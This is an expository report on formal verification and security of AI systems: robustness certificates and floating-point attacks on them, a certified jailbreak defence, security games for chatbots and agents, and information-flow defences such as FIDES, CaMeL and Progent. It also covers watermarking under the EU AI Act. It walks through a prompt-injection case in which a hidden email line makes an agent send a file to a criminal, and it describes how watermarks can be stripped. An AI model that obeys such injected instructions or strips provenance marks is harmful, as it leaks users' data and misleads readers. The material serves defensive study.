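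ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. The assessor defines a domain, the set of inputs over which a property should hold, and then selects properties to prove. The main property for altered inputs is stability, meaning that the output stays the same or within limits across the domain. Other properties concern how strongly the output reacts to changes, which parts of the input influence it, and which states a network can reach when it controls something.

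The standard sets no radius and no minimum certified accuracy, and neither does Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust. One maker could therefore follow the standard with a radius of 1/255 and another with 8/255. A regulator would have to set the radius and the minimum accuracy, as with ε.

### False certificates from rounding

Most verification tools use exact real numbers in their calculations, but the computer that runs the network rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries.

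Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited floating-point rounding errors in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They attacked an exact tool, MIPVerify, on networks that classified handwritten digits and small photos. They gradually dimmed an image until the tool could only just certify it. At that point, the most damaging change within the radius left the correct class barely ahead, so rounding could change the result. They then searched nearby and found altered images that the network misclassified when run, although the tool had certified that none existed. They also constructed a network for which a bounding tool gave false results.

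The first attack works only on an image at the very edge of what the tool can certify, so rounding would probably change an honest maker's certified accuracy very little. The second is more worrying for conformity assessment, because a dishonest maker could design a network to pass. Smoothing has a similar weakness. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein gave an example in which the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, even though a change of size 0.8 alters the output.

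A tool can round every bound outwards so that the range includes any rounding error in the network. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool, which came third in 2026, handles rounding correctly on ordinary processors, but they don't make that claim for graphics chips. Alternatively, a maker can avoid rounding by using a network that calculates only with integers. An assessor can also require the top score to exceed the second-highest by more than the largest possible rounding error.

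The organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, used to accept counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and required the altered input to lie exactly within the limits. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the implementation. A certificate should therefore name the software and processor it covers.

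The file format also leaves room for doubt. Verification tools usually receive networks in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of its operations, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, the central operation in many image classifiers, in a single sentence.

### Changes that distance does not capture

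Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. They can crop a banned picture, mirror it or put a frame around it to get it past a filter, or put tape on a road sign to fool a car's camera. People still recognise the picture or the sign, but the pixels have changed far more than any radius in the table allows.

Researchers can define the permitted changes differently, but the results are still modest. One set of problems in VNN-COMP covers slight movements of a robot's camera, and its examples are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that real-world testing and scaling to large models remain problems. The review excluded papers on security, so it provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

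The definition is more useful when the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, with properties that let some sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%. Engineers can estimate how far a sensor may be off, so the radius has a physical meaning. Seven tools solved all 62 of the resulting problems. A regulator could already reasonably require certificates for networks of this kind.

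Text has no comparable measure. "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol" differ by one word but give opposite advice. Two sentences with the same meaning may also have no words in common. Verification tools therefore usually work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent sentences. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between these numbers and what they represent the "embedding gap".

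The safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP show this gap. Their designers produced misspelled and reworded versions of medical questions and of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They converted every version into 30 numbers and, for each question, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A tool has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or find a point where it doesn't. The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems, certifying 418 boxes and finding counterexamples in 662.

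A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A certified box may contain a sentence with a different meaning and may leave out a rewording that an attacker thinks of later. The certificate also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers.

### Certificates for language models

In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues trained small text classifiers with a provable guarantee that covers every combination of permitted synonym substitutions. Their film review classifier was about 75% accurate under attack. The guarantee applies to words rather than embeddings, but it depends on the list of synonyms and doesn't cover changes to sentence structure.

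*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends bounding methods to GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It gives certified bounds for attention in the first two of the model's twelve layers, tested on five text samples. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of another. These bounds fall far short of guaranteeing anything about what the model writes, and current chatbots are much larger than GPT-2.

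Certification methods that don't depend on a model's internals can be used on larger models. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues published a certified defence against a jailbreak that adds a string of odd-looking characters to the end of a harmful request. Their program, erase-and-check, deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. It runs a safety filter on the full request and every shortened version, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of these versions is the original request. The program therefore catches altered requests at least as often as the filter catches the originals, which was more than 90% of the time with Meta's Llama 2 as the filter. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the attacker rephrases instead of adding to, and for those the maker has only test results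 to rely on.

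## Formal security definitions for language models and agents

A robustness certificate covers small changes to one input, and erase-and-check covers one kind of jailbreak. In March 2026, Villa and colleagues proposed a pair of games meant to cover every kind of attack on classifiers, chatbots and agents. An agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment service. Other researchers have chosen one narrow property of agents, whether untrusted text can influence an action, and written software that enforces it.

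### Completeness and security as games

Villa and colleagues represent an AI system as two algorithms. LEARN turns training data into a model, in one or more rounds. INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The context is everything else the model reads, such as the developer's instructions or an email that a tool fetched. For an agent, the result is a program that the system runs. A predicate, φ, takes the prompt, context and result and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

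The completeness game measures how well the system works when nobody tampers with it:

1. The referee collects training data and runs LEARN until the model is finished.
2. An algorithm B, which hasn't seen the model, writes a prompt and a context.
3. The referee runs INFER on them.
4. The system succeeds if φ returns 1.

A system is "p-complete" if it succeeds with probability at least p for every efficient B. In the security game, an attacker takes B's place and wins if φ returns 0. Four flags determine what he may do:

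| Flag | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| see_model | Inspect the model's weights | Searching by computer for a string that breaks the refusals |
| inject_learn | Replace training data | Hiding bomb instructions in recipe pages, so that a question about the recipe brings them up |
| inject_infer | Write the context | Hiding instructions in an email |
| black_box | Query the finished model before he attacks | Trying hundreds of prompts on a public chatbot |

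A second predicate cancels trivial wins. An attacker who has trained the model to believe that elephants can fly gets no credit for asking whether they can. His score is:

Advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

The subtraction excludes failures that would happen without an attack. If p is 95% and the attacker makes the system fail in 30% of games, the attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If p is 50% and the attacker makes the system fail in 60% of games, the advantage is only 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, although this system fails twice as often. A rule that limited only the advantage would favour the worse product, so it would also need to set a minimum for p.

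That minimum is hard to set because "every efficient B" includes a B that prints a known jailbreak. Villa and colleagues note that the completeness game is the security game with only inject_infer enabled. If one published prompt always makes a chatbot fail, p is 0, the expected failure rate is 100%, and no attacker can have an advantage. A standards committee would have to replace "every B" with a specified set of users and tasks.

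The security game also lets the attacker write the prompt in every setting. A bound proved this way would hold for honest users too, but the game doesn't isolate the case people most often worry about with agents, in which an honest user's agent reads a malicious email. An agent that resisted every such email would still fail the security definition if its own user could jailbreak it.

### The theorem on confidential training data

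Villa and colleagues prove that a model can't keep all its training data confidential and still be useful. In their confidentiality game, the attacker supplies n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. The referee tosses a coin to choose a candidate, trains the model and shows it to the attacker, who guesses which candidate went in. Let a be the largest margin by which any attacker's success rate exceeds 50%. Then:

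p ≤ 1/2 + n × a

The proof uses a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs. Swapping the label on one training picture can change the probability of the model's answer to a new picture by at most 2a, because an attacker could use that answer as his guess in the confidentiality game. Swapping all n labels can therefore change it by at most 2na. But a classifier trained on swapped labels should call cats "dogs" as reliably as the original called them "cats", since the names are arbitrary, so the probability of the original answer falls from p to 1 − p. The difference, 2p − 1, is at most 2na, which gives the formula.

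In cryptography, *a* would be tiny. If *a* is 2^-40 and there are a million pictures, the classifier can be right at most 50.0001% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

Differential privacy allows a much larger margin. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0, an attacker who starts from even odds can reach 73% certainty, so a can be as large as 0.23. For as few as three pictures, the formula then gives a limit above 100%, which restricts nothing. The theorem rules out only confidentiality as strong as encryption for every training example, and models trained with differential privacy, such as VaultGemma, do learn. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it claims that existing approaches to confidentiality "fundamentally conflict with completeness". The proof also assumes that performance doesn't depend on what the categories are called, which is false for a language model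 already trained on text containing the word "cat".

The paper's practical advice is more convincing. A developer can treat confidential data differently during training, remove it before training, or add to φ the condition that results contain none of it. Each option requires someone to identify the confidential data, which Villa and colleagues point out is another classification problem for AI.

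### Splitting the predicate

The paper's other theorem concerns systems built from two models. Suppose φ consists of two conditions, such as "harmless" (φ1) and "useful" (φ2). A "creative" model proposes an answer that should meet φ2. A "boring" model then accepts or rejects it according to φ1, and the user gets an empty reply if it rejects. If the boring model is right with probability p1 and the creative one with probability p2, the whole system satisfies:

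p ≥ p1 + p2 − 1

If a system's two parts succeed 98% and 95% of the time, the system succeeds at least 93% of the time, because it gives a bad answer only when at least one part makes a mistake. The failure rates under attack add up in the same way.

The formula seems to need a convention that the proof sketch doesn't state. If the creative model proposes a useful but harmful answer and the boring model correctly rejects it, neither has made a mistake, yet the user gets nothing useful. The formula holds only if that empty reply counts as a success. A rule-maker would have to decide openly when empty replies count, because if they always do, a chatbot that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

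The theorem helps organise an assessment, since different teams can examine the two models separately, but it doesn't make either model easier to build. Villa and colleagues expect the boring model to be about as complex as the creative one, which fits known limits on guardrails.

### Who decides what φ is

Laboratories cannot run these games as written, because deciding who won requires computing φ, and usefulness has no algorithmic definition. Villa and colleagues leave φ to whoever sets the system's objectives.

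They accept that if a developer wants its model to tell people that elephants can fly, a model that does so meets its objectives. Under that φ, an attacker would win by getting the model to say that elephants can't fly. A security proof would be valid, but it would protect the falsehood. McLean's System Z had the same defect because it satisfied a definition that permitted giving every file to everybody.

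A laboratory could use a panel of reviewers or another AI model in place of φ, but it would then measure only how often an attacker produces answers that the substitute rejects. The results would miss an attacker who can fool both the product and the substitute.

Splitting φ into parts helps in one way, because a program can compute some of the parts, such as whether an agent is about to send a file to an address the user never mentioned.

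### Following labels through one task

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, requires no judgement about harm. For an agent, it means that two runs with the same request but different untrusted text must lead to the same protected action:

action(request, email 1) = action(request, email 2)

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for agents written in a small formal language. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a working system from Microsoft. Both rely on labels that record where data came from.

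Suppose Priya asks her agent to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary and the file forecast.pdf to her manager, Dana. A criminal has broken into the supplier's account and added a hidden instruction to the email to send him forecast.pdf. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people on both lists may read it.

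An ordinary agent with labels added would proceed like this:

1. Priya's request is trusted, so the conversation starts out trusted.
2. The agent fetches the email. The email tool labels the text untrusted and lists Priya, Dana and the supplier as readers, because they sent or received it.
3. The text joins the conversation, and the whole conversation becomes untrusted, since nobody can reliably tell which words influenced a language model's next output.
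4. The model obeys the hidden line and asks to send forecast.pdf to the criminal. This request inherits the untrusted label.
5. An ordinary program, the policy engine, checks the request before any tool runs. The policy requires trusted requests for consequential actions, so the engine refuses.

The attack fails, but Priya's task fails too. The engine would also refuse a request to send the file to Dana, because that request would come from the same untrusted conversation.

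FIDES avoids this by keeping the email away from the model that plans:

1. FIDES stores the email's text under a name such as email_0 and shows the planning model only the name. The conversation stays trusted.
2. The planning model asks a second, "quarantined" model to summarise email_0. The quarantined model has no tools. FIDES stores the summary as summary_0, also untrusted.
3. The planning model asks to send summary_0 and forecast.pdf to Dana. It chose the action, the file and the recipient from Priya's words alone, so these are trusted.
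4. The policy requires a trusted action and recipient but permits untrusted text in the message. Dana may read both the email and the forecast, so the engine allows the request.

The hidden line can still spoil the summary, but it can't change who receives the file. If Priya had instead asked the agent to send the file to "the address in the email", the quarantined model would have extracted that address and FIDES would have labelled it untrusted. The engine would then have refused to send the file, even if the address were genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* has a similar example, in which a recipient's address extracted from an email keeps its untrusted label.

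Some tasks require the planning model to use information from untrusted text. For example, if a user wants a calendar event created only when an email asks for a meeting, the planning model's next step depends on the email's content. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and give the planning model only that answer. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but a single bit can't carry an address or a new instruction. Strictly speaking, this violates noninterference, because different emails now lead to different actions. The quarantined model also extracts the date and guests from the email, so the email's sender can choose who is invited.

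For confidential data, Costa and colleagues guarantee explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers secrets that the agent copies into something outsiders can see, but not what outsiders can infer from its choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads a secret memo and then fetches exchange rates from a public website only if the memo mentions a foreign merger. The website's operator could learn about the merger from the visit, even though the agent sent none of the memo's text. Noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

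### CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading even more sharply. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, to extract facts from emails and documents. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and runs a policy function before each tool call. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison came up with the idea of using two models.

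Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tools with 97 user tasks. Attackers hide instructions in the data that the tools return. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest and the security as much better than that of prompt-based defences, such as repeating the user's request after each piece of outside text.

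Costa and colleagues report fuller figures for FIDES, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table counts only the attacks left after their manual review, and its task success rates are for runs without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
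| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, all on Slack. Costa and colleagues excluded three kinds of cases from their counts: those where AgentDojo recorded a success although the policy engine had blocked the action; those where the policy permitted the action, such as posting a Slack message without a link; and "text-to-text" attacks, which change what the agent writes but not which tools it uses.

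The labels were also better than a company could expect in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but someone labelling a real email system doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

"Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control" describes the loss of usefulness as modest, but its figures for GPT-4o don't support this. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with policy checks completed 50%. The small loss it reports, 6.3 percentage points, is for a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with the policy checks switched off. With the checks on, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks, and 16 points higher when it used o1. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o or o1, so they would probably make fewer mistakes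 with the stored variables.

Better models won't solve every task. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to decide what to do from the data it reads, for example by opening a file and following the instructions in it. The policy engine can't distinguish this from an attack, so it blocks both. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and hidden from the model, so it judged by the amounts alone, decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the agent broke no label rule, but it had made the decision without seeing most of the evidence.

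AgentDojo's figures for task success during attacks should be interpreted with similar care. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attack has replaced the bill's contents, even a perfectly secure agent can't pay it.

### Progent and Conseca

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent may use and with what arguments, instead of labelling data as FIDES and CaMeL do. For Priya's task, the rules might let the agent read the supplier's email and send forecast.pdf to Dana. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows, including one that would send the file to the criminal. It checks calls between the agent and its tools, so developers don't have to redesign the agent.

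A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. The danger is that a malicious email could persuade this model to add a rule in the criminal's favour. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. The solver looks for any tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones wouldn't. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically:

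calls allowed by new rules ⊆ calls allowed by old rules

In Progent, a change to an agent's rules needs approval unless a solver shows that it doesn't expand the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues prove that the permissions can't grow without this approval. Villa and colleagues, reviewing an earlier version of Progent, had warned that a malicious email might get the language model to loosen the rules. The solver check addresses this risk as long as the approver is careful.

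Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But in this test Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the result mainly shows how well GPT-4o writes rules and owes little to the theorem. Rules written once from the user's request and never changed already reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to check.

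On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

Conseca also has a language model write a policy for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that no fixed policy can fit a general-purpose assistant. For example, deleting an email may be right if the user wants to clear out junk but wrong if the email matters. The model writes the policy using only trusted information, in a form that people can check. An ordinary program then enforces the policy on each action.

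Villa and colleagues object that Conseca uses one language model to protect another, so the defence is open to the same attacks. This objection is less convincing if the model that writes the policy really receives only trusted text, since a malicious email then can't reach it. Their stronger objection is that Conseca checks one action at a time, so a planning model that an attacker has taken over could combine several permitted actions into a harmful plan. For example, it could copy a confidential file into a shared folder and later invite an outsider to that folder.

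| System | What the check examines | Where the policy comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Python functions run before each tool call | Trusts the initial request completely |
| FIDES | Integrity and permitted readers of each value | Rules that people assign to each tool | Needs correct labels on all data |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | A language model, with approval for expansions | Careless approval |
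| Conseca | Each proposed action | A language model that sees only trusted information | Harmful sequences of permitted actions |

### Attacks outside the guarantees

All four systems control actions, so none of them stops false text from misleading a person. Suppose an email from the supplier's hacked account gives new bank details, and the agent repeats them in its summary. Dana reads the summary and pays the criminal herself, even though the agent took only permitted actions and its labels were correct throughout. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, along with attacks that work within the permissions a task needs. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy the best laptop under a certain price, a seller's hidden text may lead the agent to choose that seller's laptop, and the rules allow the purchase.

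Software can enforce a security policy correctly and still allow harm if the policy is badly written. If an administrator allows an agent to post to any Slack channel, an attack that posts confidential text to a public channel breaks no rule about tools or arguments. Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have forwarded it since. They note that a company might relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector clears it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the security guarantee.

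Asking the user to confirm actions is a common remedy, but Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue". People who have approved fifty harmless requests tend to approve the next one without reading it. Progent's low rate of expansions helps, but a busy agent may still produce several requests a day, and one careless approval can be enough for an attack to succeed.

The user's own request can also contain an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as a gap, along with manipulated output and side channels such as timing. If a user copies a paragraph from a website into a request, the planning model receives untrusted text labeled as trusted. Multi-agent systems can have the same problem, because one agent's message may become another's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines injections that pass between agents in this way.

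Attacks can also be delayed, because an agent with long-term memory may save a sentence from a malicious document and act on it weeks later, after the sentence's label has been lost. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) examined 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests such attacks. One author classified all the papers, so the detailed counts are uncertain, but AgentDojo's results clearly can't show how well any of these systems would resist delayed attacks.

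### Parts that an assessor could check as ordinary software

The policy engine in these systems closely resembles the reference monitor that the US Air Force's panel recommended in 1972. A laboratory that knows nothing about language models could verify several things:

- Every tool call goes through the engine. Progent's simplest installation, a proxy between the agent and its external tools, misses any tools built into the agent itself.
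- Labels combine correctly. Test vectors could include a trusted value joined to an untrusted one, or two files with different lists of readers.
- The engine allows and refuses the right calls for a given policy.
- The quarantined model has no tools, and the planning model never receives the text that the system is supposed to hide from it.
- In Progent, the solver recognises every expansion of the rules in a set of prepared examples.

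Some of these security properties could be proved, not just tested. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends writing CaMeL's plans in a language with fewer features, which would make them easier to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, for the same purpose.

Other parts need different evidence. Someone who knows the company's data has to judge whether the labels and the policy are right. Only tests can show how often the agent finishes its tasks, how often its summaries are false, or how well a language model writes rules.

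A certificate for such an agent should name the policy, the labels and every tool, because adding one unlabelled tool could let untrusted text reach a protected action. Replacing the language model affects the guarantee in FIDES or CaMeL less, because that guarantee doesn't depend on the model behaving well. After replacing the model, the assessor would have to repeat the usefulness tests but could keep the results for the policy engine.

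## Watermarks and the duty to mark AI-generated content

The labels in FIDES and CaMeL exist only inside the agent, so when Dana reads the summary of the supplier's email, nothing in the text shows her that an AI model wrote it. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act addresses this problem by requiring providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect its origin. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

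The Act does not quantify any of these four words. But the main technique for marking text is a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, and cryptographers have precisely defined several properties of watermarks. This makes Article 50(2) an unusually good candidate for a formal definition.

### The dates and the code of practice

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. In July the European Union amended the Act to give providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

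The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of that month, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content* web page. Anthropic also signed and began watermarking Claude's output worldwide, as *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August.

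Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. But unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of compliance.

For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, the code generally requires two layers of marking, which are digitally signed metadata recording that the content is AI-generated and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark. The National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* points out that the first draft required several layers for everything.

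Providers must also offer a detector, usually free of charge and open to anyone who may see the content. They may restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and the police, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people.

### Formal properties for the legal words

A watermarking scheme consists of two algorithms. The first changes how the model generates output, using a secret key, and the second uses the key to decide whether a given text carries the mark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define two error rates for such a scheme. The false-negative rate is the probability that the detector misses the model's own unaltered output. The false-positive rate is at most ε if, for every text y that doesn't come from the watermarked model:

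Pr[detector flags y] ≤ ε

The probability here is over the random choice of the key, so a provider can prove a bound without knowing anything about how people write. Programs that look for signs of AI authorship in unmarked text can't offer such a bound, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which several of them were biased against non-native writers of English. The bound doesn't protect a journalist who quotes a long chatbot reply in her article, because the quoted text depends on the key, and the detector may flag the whole article.

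The two error rates fit the term "reliable" well, which the code explains as accurately telling AI-generated content from other content. But the code's glossary describes an "error rate" as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated, so a detector that never flags anything would have an error rate of zero. The code avoids this problem only by separately requiring providers to test whether their detectors find the providers' own marks.

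"Robust" covers two formal properties. Robustness to editing means that the detector still finds the mark after any change within a stated limit. Unforgeability means that nobody without the key can produce a new text that the detector attributes to the provider. This resembles NIST's target for digital signatures. The code includes unforgeability under robustness, which covers whether a detector can tell that somebody has tampered with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin.

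Robustness and unforgeability conflict. Suppose a chatbot writes 400 words on a medicine and somebody inserts "not" into one sentence. A robust detector should still flag the text, even though the provider never gave that advice. A digital signature on the metadata would expose the change, because it is valid only for the exact content the provider signed. The watermark and the signature therefore complement each other for files, but plain text has only the watermark. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) claims to combine robustness and unforgeability in one watermark for text. A standard that requires both properties would have to define how far a text may change before it counts as a forgery.

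Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined a further property, undetectability, in 2023. In their game, the attacker sends any number of prompts to either the original model or the watermarked one, then guesses which it is. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient attacker without the key can do more than negligibly better than chance. They gave a scheme with this property, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A model normally uses random numbers to choose each token. Their scheme replaces most of these with numbers that are calculated from the key and the earlier text and look random to anyone without the key.

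Article 50(2) does not require undetectability. The code's term "imperceptible" is weaker because it refers only to what people notice, while undetectability means that no efficient program can tell marked text from unmarked text without the key. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), experts have rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. For an undetectable watermark, this follows from the definition, since any efficient test that found the marked text worse could also be used to tell it from unmarked text. For other watermarks, someone has to measure the effect on quality.

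Undetectability is hard to combine with the requirement that marking be "interoperable". By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it easier to check content from different providers. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which provider's detector to use. Anyone can then use the signpost to tell marked text from unmarked text, so the output as a whole is no longer undetectable. Zhang and colleagues mention another approach. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes how to embed a cryptographic signature in the text itself, which anyone can verify.

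The term "effective" has no formal counterpart. Under the code, marking is effective if people can access and understand the detection results, and it explicitly provides no quantitative measure for this.

### The statistical test for text

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one of the simplest watermarks for text in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the key and the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary, here half, on a "green", or marked, list. It then slightly raises the probability of the tokens on the list. The list changes from token to token, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words.

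The detector recreates each list with the key and counts how many tokens in the text were on theirs. An author who doesn't know the key will hit the marked list about half the time by chance. For n tokens, the test measures how far the count is from n/2, in standard deviations:

z = (marked tokens − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and 130 of them are marked. An unmarked text would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1:

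z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Under the bell curve, an unmarked text has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring this high. If a university checked 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves and flagged every essay with at least this score, it would wrongly accuse about one student. At the threshold Zhang and colleagues call standard, a z of 1.645, the false-positive rate is 5%, so the university would wrongly accuse about 5,000.

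The length of the text matters a great deal. The table shows the result when 65% of the tokens are marked.

| Tokens | Marked tokens | z | Chance for an unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The threshold also determines how much AI text the detector misses. Suppose the model chooses marked tokens 65% of the time and the detector flags 200-token texts with at least 130 of them. The model's texts contain 130 on average, so the detector misses almost half. Lowering the threshold to 120 would reduce the misses to about 6% but raise the false-positive rate to about 1 in 430. With longer texts, both error rates can be low. At 400 tokens, a threshold of 243 keeps the false-positive rate at about 1 in 90,000, and the detector misses only about 3% of the model's texts.

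The figure of 1 in 90,000 comes from the bell curve, which is an approximation. Adding up the exact probabilities for 200 coin tosses gives about 1 in 75,000. Both calculations assume that each token is an independent toss. If a leaflet repeats the same slogan ten times, the same chance matches count ten times, and the real false-positive rate is higher than calculated. A detector can correct for this by counting repeated passages only once.

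Interoperability also makes false positives more frequent. Someone who doesn't know which system might have written a text may run every provider's detector on it. If there are 100 detectors, each with its own key and a false-positive rate of 1 in 90,000, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human-written text is about 1 in 900.

Length is also only a rough guide to whether a watermark can work, because watermarking depends on the model having a choice between good tokens. If a user asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, there may be only one correct answer, in which case no scheme can watermark it. A 300-token list of European capitals in alphabetical order has the same problem, but it is long enough for the code to require a watermark.

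### The impossibility result

Zhang and colleagues distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A watermark is strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. It is weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether another answer to the same prompt is at least as good as the marked one.
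- Good answers are connected by small changes, and the attacker has a way of making random changes that preserve quality often enough to move widely among them.

Under these assumptions, an efficient attacker can turn almost any marked answer into one that is at least as good and that the detector very probably won't flag. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme, and may have much less computing power than the provider. The attack works because the detector must have a low false-positive rate. To avoid flagging human-written text, it has to treat most good answers to a prompt as unmarked, which leaves the attacker many equally good alternatives.

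The first assumption relies on the common intuition that judging an answer is no harder than writing one. This seems plausible for a school essay but less so for specialised work that the attacker doesn't understand. The second fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but such an answer can't be watermarked either. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

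They also tested an attack on three published text watermarking schemes, using Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For Kirchenbauer's scheme, the attack lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the usual threshold. GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones. These results come from a small model from 2023, but the theorem doesn't depend on which model produced the text.

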